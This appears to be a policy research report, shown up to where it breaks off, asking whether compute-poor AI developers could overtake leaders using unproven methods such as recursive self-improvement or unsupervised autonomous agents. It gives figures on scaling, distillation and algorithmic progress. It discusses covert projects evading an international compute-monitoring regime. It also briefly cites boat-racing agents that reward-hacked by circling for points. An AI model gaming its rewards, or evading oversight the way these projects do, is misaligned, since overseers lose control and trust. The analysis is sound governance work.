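# Unproven AI methods as a way for far-behind developers to overtake the leader

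## The question and the argument behind it

The developers that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems tend to be the ones with the most computing power. A developer with a small fraction of that power can copy their methods, later and on a smaller scale, or try a way of building AI that nobody has yet shown to work at the highest level. Some people who study AI risk worry about the second option because a method that few people understand might produce a powerful system whose behavior nobody can vouch for. The worry applies to today's commercial market and also to proposed international agreements on AI, where rules that count chips would do little to restrict a method that needs few of them.

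### Compute and the standard method

Compute means the chips that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems, and the computing operations those chips carry out. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) count it as one of three technical inputs, along with data and algorithms, all of which depend on skilled people. Compute is the only one of the three that cannot be copied. Unlike a published algorithm, which anyone can download for almost nothing, a chip doing one developer's work cannot do another's at the same time.

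Leading developers today follow some version of one recipe, the standard method. They start with a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of human writing. Each wrong guess slightly changes the network's weights, internal numbers of which there may be hundreds of billions. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of what it knows. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. At first, the rewards were based mostly on people's ratings of answers. Developers now increasingly use tasks that a program can check, such as coding and mathematical proofs, and this practice has produced much of their recent progress in reasoning and computer use, according to *Scaling works. These researchers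 are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer.

Why has more compute bought more capability? Part of the answer is a historical pattern that the AI researcher Rich Sutton named the Bitter Lesson in 2019. Researchers who built their own knowledge into programs by hand made quick gains, and then lost to simple, general methods that could soak up more compute. The other part is a measured regularity, the scaling law. Researchers score a language model by its loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the next word badly. For a given architecture and training procedure, loss falls with training compute roughly as a power law, which in its simplest form reads

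L = a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and a and b are constants that depend on the method. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b). If b were 0.05, to pick a number for illustration, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and the next 11 per cent would again cost ten times as much. The returns are steady enough to plan around, and each step is far more expensive than the one before. Sastry and colleagues add that the laws predict loss much better than they predict particular skills, which can appear suddenly.

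The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. Over the same period, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from spending more money on more chips. A developer without the money, or without permission to buy the chips, soon cannot keep up.

### What counts as far behind, and what it takes to pass

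In this report, the leader is the developer with the most capable systems and the most compute. A far-behind developer has about a tenth of the leader's compute or less, and no prospect of closing the gap by buying chips. The one-tenth threshold comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls developers below it "compute-poor". In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

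Such a developer might try to catch up, which means reaching the leader's level by the leader's own method. It can reconstruct techniques from published papers, hire people who know them, or use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Leapfrogging is more ambitious and means using a different method to overtake the leader. Epoch AI similarly argues that copying and distillation mainly help a developer keep up, because the leader moves on while the copy is in training, and that only new algorithms or better data of its own give the developer a chance to overtake. Catching up can still make leapfrogging easier, since a developer close to the frontier has a smaller gap to close.

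A little arithmetic shows how much a leap demands. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a method yields for a given amount of compute. To put better ideas and more chips on one scale, researchers use a quantity that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* sets out:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is the number of times more compute the old method would have needed to reach the same capability. Give the leader ten units of compute and the far-behind developer one. If both adopt a trick that makes training four times as efficient, they have forty units of effective compute against four, and the gap is still tenfold. The far-behind developer draws level only with a tenfold gain that the leader does not share, and it passes the leader only with more than that. If the leader then learns the trick, the old ratio returns.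 (The formula assumes that a trick helps equally at every scale, which Epoch AI calls an oversimplification.)

### Four methods, and three meanings of "unproven"

An unproven method is a way of building AI that nobody has shown can reach frontier capability and whose failures researchers have studied little. Four such methods matter most here.

- Open-ended evolutionary search generates many variants of a program or model, keeps those that are promising or simply new, and breeds further variants from them without a fixed final goal.
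- Recursive self-improvement has AI systems improve the AI systems that succeed them, so that each round helps the next, and in its aggressive form people review little between rounds.
- Autonomous agents pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and a developer short of staff and compute might leave them to do its research with hardly anyone checking.
- Architectures that resist inspection carry out their reasoning in internal numbers (latent reasoning), where the usual systems write out at least part of theirs in words (a chain of thought) that a person can read.

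None of these methods is exclusive to developers that are far behind. Transformer reports that the heads of frontier companies also intend to build AI that recursively improves itself. A far-behind developer would differ in relying on such a method to make up for compute it lacks. The same article surveys start-ups that pursue other methods, including world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment responds to actions), reinforcement learning with no human data, and hybrids of neural networks with explicit rules. Some of these start-ups have raised a billion dollars or more, so developers with unusual methods are not always short of money.

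"Unproven" can mean three different things. A method may never reach frontier capability, however much effort goes into it. It may work but behave in ways its developers cannot predict, especially in situations they never tested. Or its workings may be too hard to inspect for interpretability research, which tries to explain what a model computes internally in terms people can understand.

In the 1970s, AI researchers built a diagnostic program by asking doctors how they spot bacterial infections and transcribing the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. A patient reader could follow the rules, trace how the program had reached a diagnosis and work out what it would conclude about the next patient. But the rules left out whatever the doctors could not put into words, and systems of this kind broke easily. A developer that relied on hand-written rules today would be using a method that is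 unproven because it may well not work, though its behaviour would be fairly predictable and anyone could inspect its workings.

The standard method is nearly the opposite, in that it plainly works but people still struggle to see inside it. In one experiment that Transformer describes, researchers trained transformers to give near-flawless driving directions for New York City, then found that the models' internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. A proven method can therefore still be poorly understood. People who call a method risky because it is unproven may have different doubts in mind. The likelihood that a method will fail is a risk to its investors, while unpredictable behaviour and unreadable workings are risks to other people, and only once the method has produced something capable enough to matter.

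### The argument and its rival

The case for concern has four premises.

1. A far-behind developer cannot win by the standard method.
2. It will therefore try an unproven one.
3. The attempt has a real chance of producing a powerful system.
4. That system would be less safe than one built the standard way.

If all four hold, a wide compute gap is itself dangerous, and anyone designing a policy that widens or preserves the gap needs to account for that danger.

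The first premise relies on the scaling law. If two developers follow the same recipe and one spends ten times as much, the bigger spender should stay ahead. "Winning" here means having the most capable system, so the premise doesn't apply to a developer that is content to sell cheaper models or serve a niche.

The second premise is about motive rather than technology. Epoch AI argues that scarcity pushes developers towards risky "moonshots" that would save a great deal of compute, while a leader with far larger training runs loses more when a gamble fails and so keeps to what it knows. The "therefore" in the argument needs some justification, since a developer that cannot win could also merge, specialise or give up.

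The third premise is technical again. It requires that some method can reach great capability with little compute, and that this developer finds it. "Powerful" has to mean broadly capable, because AI can already achieve narrow feats with little compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took about a hundredth of the training compute of models like GPT-4, according to figures from Sastry and colleagues.

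The fourth premise concerns alignment, meaning how far a system's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now heads Convergent Research, gives one reason for it in the Transformer article. A model trained on a huge sample of human writing picks up a rough approximation of human values, which developers can then adjust. A system that learns only from its own trial and error has no such starting point. In OpenAI's early days, agents that learned to play a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and ignored the finish line. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For the argument to hold, not every unproven method has to share this weakness, but there must be a reason why the methods that succeed would be worse than the standard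 one, which has its own cases of reward hacking.

The rival view is that such attempts mostly fail, and that failure is harmless. The developer spends its money and its few chips on an unlikely method, ends up with a weak system or none, and falls further behind. Someone who holds this view can accept that desperate developers take such gambles, and that a success would produce something dangerous, but still disagree about how often they succeed. In the forum discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a post about a proposal to slow AI down, one commenter argues that sudden architectural leaps that work at far below frontier compute have been rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success.

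The two sides can agree on premise 4 and still reach opposite conclusions, because the danger of an attempt is the chance that it yields a powerful system multiplied by the chance that such a system then does great harm. With invented numbers, a method that is a tenth as likely to work as a well-funded attempt by the standard method, but five times as likely to end in disaster if it works, is half as dangerous. A method that is a fifth as likely to work and ten times as likely to end in disaster if it works is twice as dangerous. The rival view also claims that failed attempts are harmless. This needs separate support from the claim that most attempts fail, because a project can fall well short of the leader and still build something that does damage.

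### An open market, or one sanctioned project

How the argument applies depends on the rules developers operate under. Today they operate in an open market, where companies can buy chips if they can afford them and export controls allow it, researchers publish and change employers, and leaders sell access to many of their models. A far-behind developer in this market has many options besides betting on unproven methods. It can copy the leaders, distil their models or compete on price. It can also work in the open, where customers and outside researchers will find some of its system's faults.

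The other setting is a hypothetical international regime in which one sanctioned project leads and any rival must hide. Several proposals resemble it. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI megaproject among the possible uses of government control over compute. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) concerns a national version, in which the United States government centralizes the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) in a single project. The government might not need to outlaw competitors, since it could impose a ban in practice by taking over the necessary chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter design, in which nobody may build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until someone can do it safely.

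The fullest treatment of hidden rivals is in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project that does not rely on a single project. The nonprofit wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China under which, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, each country regulates its own companies and everyone can verify what the others do. They write that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace. A reply on the authors' behalf in the forum discussion estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading developers had before the deal, and about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.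 It also estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then.

A hidden rival has reason to want a method that needs little compute, because chips are hard for it to get and hard to conceal in large numbers. A big AI data centre draws tens of megawatts and can cover several football fields. According to a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not, which is why the plan has legal developers progress mainly by adding compute and holds back algorithmic advances. Distillation, the cheapest shortcut on the market, also becomes harder, since inspectors would monitor how people use the strongest legal models. Secrecy also makes safety harder to check, because a hidden project cannot invite outsiders to test what it has built.

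## Whether better ideas can make up for ten times less compute

Under Premise 1, a far-behind developer cannot win by the standard method. But chips are only one factor in effective compute, so a developer with a tenth as many could catch up by getting ten times as much out of each. The example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, makes this seem plausible. Its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) within months. o1 was the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times that.

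A developer in DeepSeek's position can copy the leader's techniques, distil the leader's models or invent something better. For each option, Epoch AI asks whether it helps a developer with little compute much more than one with a lot, because a method that helps both equally doesn't narrow the gap.

### Copying and distilling

Other developers can copy a new method quickly. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although DeepMind had revealed only the outline of its design. The academics' system scored about 80 per cent on a test of how well predicted protein shapes match the real ones, compared with about 90 per cent for DeepMind's, and the academics used roughly half the compute. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of o1.

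Epoch AI still doubts that copying can make up for much of a tenfold gap. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so even with copying, they evidently still have to find out what works. One economic estimate is that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 or 3 per cent. The comparison with AI is loose, but that effect is far smaller than tenfold. Leaders also copy, since they read academic papers, can study the models that smaller rivals release openly, and hire some of those rivals' researchers.

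Distillation favours followers more, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which might come to 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). By comparison, DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models.

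It is hard to measure how much compute this saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5, a family of smaller models, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and a hundredfold or more on a test of mathematics. This gap suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to the overall saving. On a broader set of tests, a model called Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training.

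Distilled models also perform worse than the original, especially when they are very small. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a test of competition mathematics, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. The leader can also keep its best models private, and a developer that wants good reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still have to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

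### Inventing with few chips

A far-behind developer could overtake the leader only by inventing better methods, and Epoch AI isn't optimistic about that. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a leader with more compute can test more ideas. It can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. DeepSeek has invented admired techniques, such as multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs for long texts. But many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from organisations with plenty of compute.

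That doesn't prove the inventors needed all that compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much they used. Barnett, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. He chose these models because they were among the best open ones of their time and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he estimated the total number of operations used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the inventors' chips, since some ideas need many chips at once but only for a short time.

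Developing an innovation can take very little compute. The team that introduced the transformer did all its training for the paper on one machine with eight chips and used about 4 × 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek later used for R1. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which can be verified without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing one scheme for spreading training across many chips took the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Barnett credits seven of the innovations to academic groups.

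He then asked how many of the 36 could still have been developed under a strict limit on compute. About half would have been possible if each project could use no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. About the same share would have been possible with a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would not dramatically slow invention.

New methods are taking more compute to develop, though. Excluding innovations that took almost no operations, the number of operations behind each one grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. DeepSeek's work on multi-head latent attention took almost 4,000 times as many operations as the work in the transformer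 paper. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and, if it needs substantial training, 10^24 operations. That is still only a hundredth to a tenth of the operations it took to train a frontier model in 2025, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could manage it.

Barnett acknowledges several limitations in his numbers. He could count only published successes, so he left out the compute used for the failed and preliminary experiments behind them. He counted the paper that introduced an idea, but not the later work of checking that it still helps in a large model, which often takes much more compute. His list also omits post-training methods and anything that closed companies such as OpenAI keep to themselves. However, his numbers may overstate the compute needed, because most of these researchers were not trying to save it. Under a strict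 limit, they would probably have run smaller experiments and given up on bad ideas sooner.

The most important of these gaps for a far-behind developer is the lack of large-scale tests. A small experiment may be enough to come up with an idea but far too small to show how useful the idea is.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced that gain. They removed modern refinements from small transformers and measured how much more compute the stripped-down versions needed. Most refinements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with estimates from other studies included, the combined gain at small scale was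 less than a factor of 100.

The team then compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text in sequence. They trained both at a range of sizes up to 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The team's curves imply a factor of about 77 for compute budgets typical of 2017. In the power law L = a · C^(−b), the transformer has a larger b, so its advantage grows with compute. The refinements since 2017 barely changed b, so they save about the same factor at any size.

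When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute budgets of 2023, they found a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move to transformers and a correction, published in 2022, to how developers split compute between a bigger model and more training text. For someone training with 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than chips did. The team concludes that developers with large compute budgets have gained more from new algorithms than those with small budgets.

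A method could even look worse than its rival in a small test and turn out better in a large one. Take two invented curves, with C in arbitrary units of compute:

old method: L = 10 · C^(−0.10)

new method: L = 12 · C^(−0.15)

A developer with 10 units of compute gets a loss of 7.9 from the old method and 8.5 from the new one. Lower loss is better, so it drops the new method. A leader with 100 units gets 6.3 from the old method and 6.0 from the new one, so it adopts the new one. The two methods give the same loss at about 38 units. The new method is half as efficient as the old one at 10 units, 1.6 times as efficient at 100, and about five times as efficient at 1,000.

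Gundlach and colleagues raise such crossings as a possibility, but they didn't observe one. The transformer was already ahead in their small tests, and its lead grew with scale. Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. An OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5, quoted by Epoch AI, says that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Either way, a developer with enough compute for a large test can find out how well the idea works at scale.

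*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme version of this scale effect as a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which the developer needs more chips to benefit from further improvements. Suppose the leader has T = 100, the far-behind developer has T = 10, and an invention known to both raises A from 5 to 50. The leader's capability rises from 500 to 5,000 and the far-behind developer's rises from 50 to 100, so the gap between them widens from tenfold to fiftyfold.

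Researchers disagree about how far to trust this evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the scale effect as conclusively shown. Epoch AI is more cautious, because Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute that they had not tested. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for changes in the exponents across published models and found a negligible effect. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better.

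*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also points out that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because large budgets were what they had. If so, there could be methods that suit small ones and that few people have looked for. This is a real opening for a far-behind developer, though so far a conjecture. (Some people go further and expect a wholly different method that needs almost no compute.)

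Better data may be a more practical way to catch up. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that what people call algorithmic progress is largely an improvement in training text. Patel and Han tested a similar claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They trained small models on combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. From the oldest to the newest, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They suspect that careful filtering matters more to small models, which have less capacity to spare for junk, than to large ones. If they are right, cleaner data gives a larger efficiency gain to the developer with less compute. But they have not tested this at larger scales, and the leader can use the same public collections.

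### Catching up and overtaking

Training a program to recognise the pictures in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of such falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer, including the leader, can reach a higher level with what it already spends.

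Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the far-behind developer has 10, and some skill requires 25 units of effective compute, so only the leader has it. Then everyone learns a technique that makes training three times as efficient. The far-behind developer rises to 30 units of effective compute and acquires the skill (the access effect). The leader rises to 300 and can reach a skill that requires 250, which nobody had before (the performance effect). The gap is still tenfold. If the far-behind developer had found the technique and kept it secret, it would have 30 units to the leader's 100.

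Pilz and colleagues describe an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, where extra compute barely improves the leader's results and others can catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. In practice, though, improvements don't reach everyone at once. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, so a follower may wait a while for the leader's latest methods.

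If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, and the far-behind developer gets those improvements without buying any chips, its 10 units are worth 10 · g^t after t years. It reaches the leader's original 100 when g^t = 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln g

At g = 3 this takes about 2.1 years, and at g = 6 about 1.3. By then a leader that has used the same improvements on the same chips has 1,000 units of effective compute. If both developers also quadruple their compute every year, roughly the historical pace, the wait at g = 3 falls to about 11 months, but the gap is still tenfold. Epoch AI finds a similar pattern among developers of open models, whose lag behind the frontier has been fairly steady.

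Nobody knows g at all precisely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale with the help of 38 benchmarks, and used it to estimate how quickly the compute behind a given score had fallen. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached each level with the least compute so far. This yields 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the results, and the post settles on an expectation of 20. At the sceptical end, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes credits core learning algorithms with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, once the transformer itself is set aside. (Byrnes says plainly that he has never trained a large language model.)

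| Source | What the estimate covers | g, per year | Years to reach the leader's old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithms only | about 1.3 | 8.8 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Designs and public data, in small models | 1.57 | 5.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly architecture and scaling, extended to large budgets | about 2.1 | 3.1 |
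| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6 (2 to 50) | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.0 |
| MIRI | Expected catch-up over the next year | 20 (2 to 200) | 0.8 |

The ranges in brackets are the researchers' own and vary in type. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The low figures leave out most of the gains from better data or from training after pretraining, and the high ones depend on benchmark scores, which developers can inflate by training for the tests. Epoch AI also reports the objection that the threefold estimate treats all developers at a given date as equally efficient, and that the true rate could be much slower. A developer that wants to match a known capability can use everyone's data and tricks, so a rate from the lower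 half of the table is probably the better guide. At those rates, it would need a year or two to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

These rates don't show whether a developer could get ahead, which would take a gain of more than tenfold that the leader doesn't share. The developer would also have to keep its method from the leader, which it might manage only for months on the open market. Pilz and colleagues note that unpublished advances still spread through leaks, job changes and independent discovery. A hidden rival under an international regime might keep its secret for longer, since it publishes nothing and its staff can't easily leave. But secrecy would also cut it off from most of the copying, hiring and distilling that help developers cope with a tenfold gap today.

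Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the difference, though it admits that its evidence is limited and that a large enough breakthrough could prove it wrong. Premise 1 therefore looks sound for the standard method. The recent step to reasoning models was an advance of about the right size. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, it was equivalent to a roughly tenfold reduction in training compute, but it requires much more computing each time someone uses the model. OpenAI made that breakthrough with a leader's compute, and its rivals matched it within months.

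## Whether developers who fall behind do change method

According to premise 2, a developer that can't make up a tenfold gap by copying, distilling or inventing within the standard method will turn to an unproven one. Many researchers are working on unproven methods today, but that alone doesn't support the premise, because many of them would do so even with unlimited compute. Better evidence would be a developer that abandoned the standard method, or decided against using it, because it was short of compute.

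A developer's motives for changing method are hard to observe, but some facts help identify them. If the people in charge argued for the method years before they ran short of compute, the shortage probably didn't cause their choice. If the leaders are adopting the method too, we don't need a compute gap to explain its appeal. The size of the change also matters. A developer that replaces one component of a transformer to save money has changed its method only slightly, and most of what researchers know about transformers still applies.

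The case for gambling on an unproven method is strongest for a developer that thinks it has little to lose. Suppose the standard method would certainly take a far-behind developer to half the leader's capability, while an unproven method has a 5 per cent chance of taking it past the leader and otherwise yields almost nothing. If only first place is worth having, the developer should gamble, since the standard method never gets it there. If customers will pay for a system half as good, it probably shouldn't. Epoch AI is right that a failed gamble costs a leader more in chips and dollars, but a small developer may lose just as large a share of its budget.

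### The new research companies

Since 2024, many researchers have left the largest AI companies and universities to found small companies, often built around a single technical idea. Investors call these companies neolabs. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in several of them, counts more than 40, which have raised $40 billion in total. Those aiming for general intelligence have raised about $15 billion, less than 4 per cent of the nearly $400 billion raised by the established frontier companies. They are therefore almost certainly far behind in compute as well.

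Four of them have made bets that differ a good deal from the standard method.

| Company | Money raised | Method | Earlier commitment to the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million, announced May 2026 | AI that does research on how to improve itself | Founders had worked on open-ended algorithms and self-improving coding agents |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Over $1 billion, April 2026 | Reinforcement learning without human data | David Silver led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research from 2013 |
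| AMI Labs | Over $1 billion | World models | Yann LeCun has spent decades arguing for designs of this kind |
| Adaption Labs | $50 million, announced February 2026 | Models that adapt to each task without retraining | Sara Hooker was criticising the field's dependence on particular hardware in 2020 |

Recursive had fewer than 30 employees and no product when it announced its funding, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Investors, including the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, still valued it at $4.65 billion. Recursive said it chose self-improvement because it is the "fastest path to superintelligence", according to the announcement quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. It thus presents self-improvement as the best method, not as a substitute for a standard method it couldn't afford.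 It is also hard to tell how far Recursive has departed from the standard method, because it did not disclose which machine-learning techniques it would use, as SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) noted at the launch.

Recursive also does not seem to expect to get by with few chips. In July 2026 it agreed to spend $410 million over several years on computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026). Jason Bennett, an AWS executive, said that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute", because every round of research generates the next experiment. Bennett has an interest in saying this because AWS sells compute, but Recursive's decision to sign the contract is some evidence that he is right.

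Silver and LeCun gave up access to enormous amounts of compute when they left Google and Meta, two of the richest companies in the industry, to pursue ideas they already held. Silver wrote that language models and other kinds of AI would succeed without him, and that he wanted a place to pursue reinforcement learning to its full extent. LeCun said before he left Meta that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling language models. If their new companies are far behind, that is largely because of the methods they chose, which is the reverse of what Premise 2 describes.

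Hooker comes closer to the premise because saving compute is one of her company's aims, but she has held that view for a long time. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, traces it to her 2020 paper "The Hardware Lottery", which argued that ideas in AI often succeed because they happen to suit the available chips. Her company's approach also still relies on the standard method, because someone first has to pay to train a large model. The approach leaves that model's weights alone and changes how it responds to each query, for example by choosing among small add-on models trained for particular tasks.

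So these founders look much more like well-funded believers than desperate laggards. Premise 2 could still be true of the market as a whole, even if no founder changes their mind. A start-up that proposed to copy OpenAI with a hundredth of its chips would have trouble finding investors, so a wide compute gap may steer money towards people with unusual ideas. Investors also have their own incentive to fund such people. Radical Ventures expects most neolabs to fall short of the frontier, but thinks that one success could pay for an investor's whole portfolio. Some of the apparent variety may be marketing. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise funding.

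Leading developers are interested in these ideas too, which makes it harder to attribute other developers' interest to their being behind. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer. Google DeepMind announced work on large world models at the start of 2025, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks there is a roughly 50 per cent chance that general intelligence still requires one or two big new ideas.

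If a neolab fails to keep up, Radical Ventures' middle scenario is that a larger company absorbs its staff and technology. In the worst case, it runs out of money and its researchers leave for established companies that offer ten times the pay. In neither scenario does the neolab try a riskier approach.

### Chinese scientists who doubt language models

Chinese developers are a better test of the premise because many have little compute for reasons outside their control, such as United States export controls that limit which chips they can buy. The Caixin commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (May 2026) claims that leading researchers and companies are quietly abandoning scaling and that China is building for an era after language models. If that were right, it would strongly support Premise 2.

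*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is the most detailed account of Chinese alternatives. It collects government plans, academic papers and public statements by prominent Chinese scientists. Many of the scientists doubt that language models can reach general intelligence by themselves. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares China's work on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. Others favour robots that learn from their surroundings, or networks modelled more closely on the brain. Some official plans support this work. A 2023 plan from Beijing's city government has a section with five items, four on large models and one on "exploring new paths".

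Lack of compute is a minor theme in the scientists' criticisms. A few complain that language models use too much computing power, but the main objections are to problems that more chips wouldn't solve. The scientists say the models make things up, reason badly and have no contact with the physical world. Hannas and colleagues point out that Western critics say much the same, and also suggest a political motive unrelated to compute, which is that the Communist Party wants AI with approved values built in, and it is hard to censor a system whose workings nobody can see.

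The dates also suggest that the interest came before the shortage. CSET published a study of Chinese research combining AI and brain science in September 2020, about two years before the United States imposed broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The shortage may since have made the alternatives more attractive to funders. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025) summarises an interview in which Zhu urged China's AI industry to explore several paths at once, including learning from "small data", rather than follow the American focus on models that need vast data and compute. Zhu had already founded his institute on the belief that language models are a dead end, so the shortage may not explain his advice, even though it sounds like advice to a country with fewer chips.

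It is also unclear how much of China's effort goes into these alternatives. Hannas and colleagues found 78 papers by keyword search and picked out 24 as examples of work on the problems of language models. Several of the 24 try to improve language models, for instance by reducing the resources needed to fine-tune them, so they are little evidence of a search for a replacement. Hannas, Chang and Chou say in another CSET report, *Wuhan's AI Development*, that large models still account for a significant part of China's AI investment, even as leading state institutes explore other approaches.

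Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, thinks human-level AI will have to act in the physical world, and that the workings of the brain may help to inspire it. He has also said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. That gives him reason to gamble on other approaches, yet his company still builds large language models. Other Chinese companies with little compute have done the same. Distillation is a more common choice than changing method, and Epoch AI notes that a developer can also aim to offer good value instead of the highest capability. Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, although Epoch AI warns that this is a skewed sample.

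### A brain-inspired model built from an ordinary one

SpikingBrain, a family of models from a team centred on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, fits the premise better. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) say they want high performance from limited resources. They also wanted to show that developers could train large models without Nvidia chips, and they used hundreds of chips from the Chinese company MetaX.

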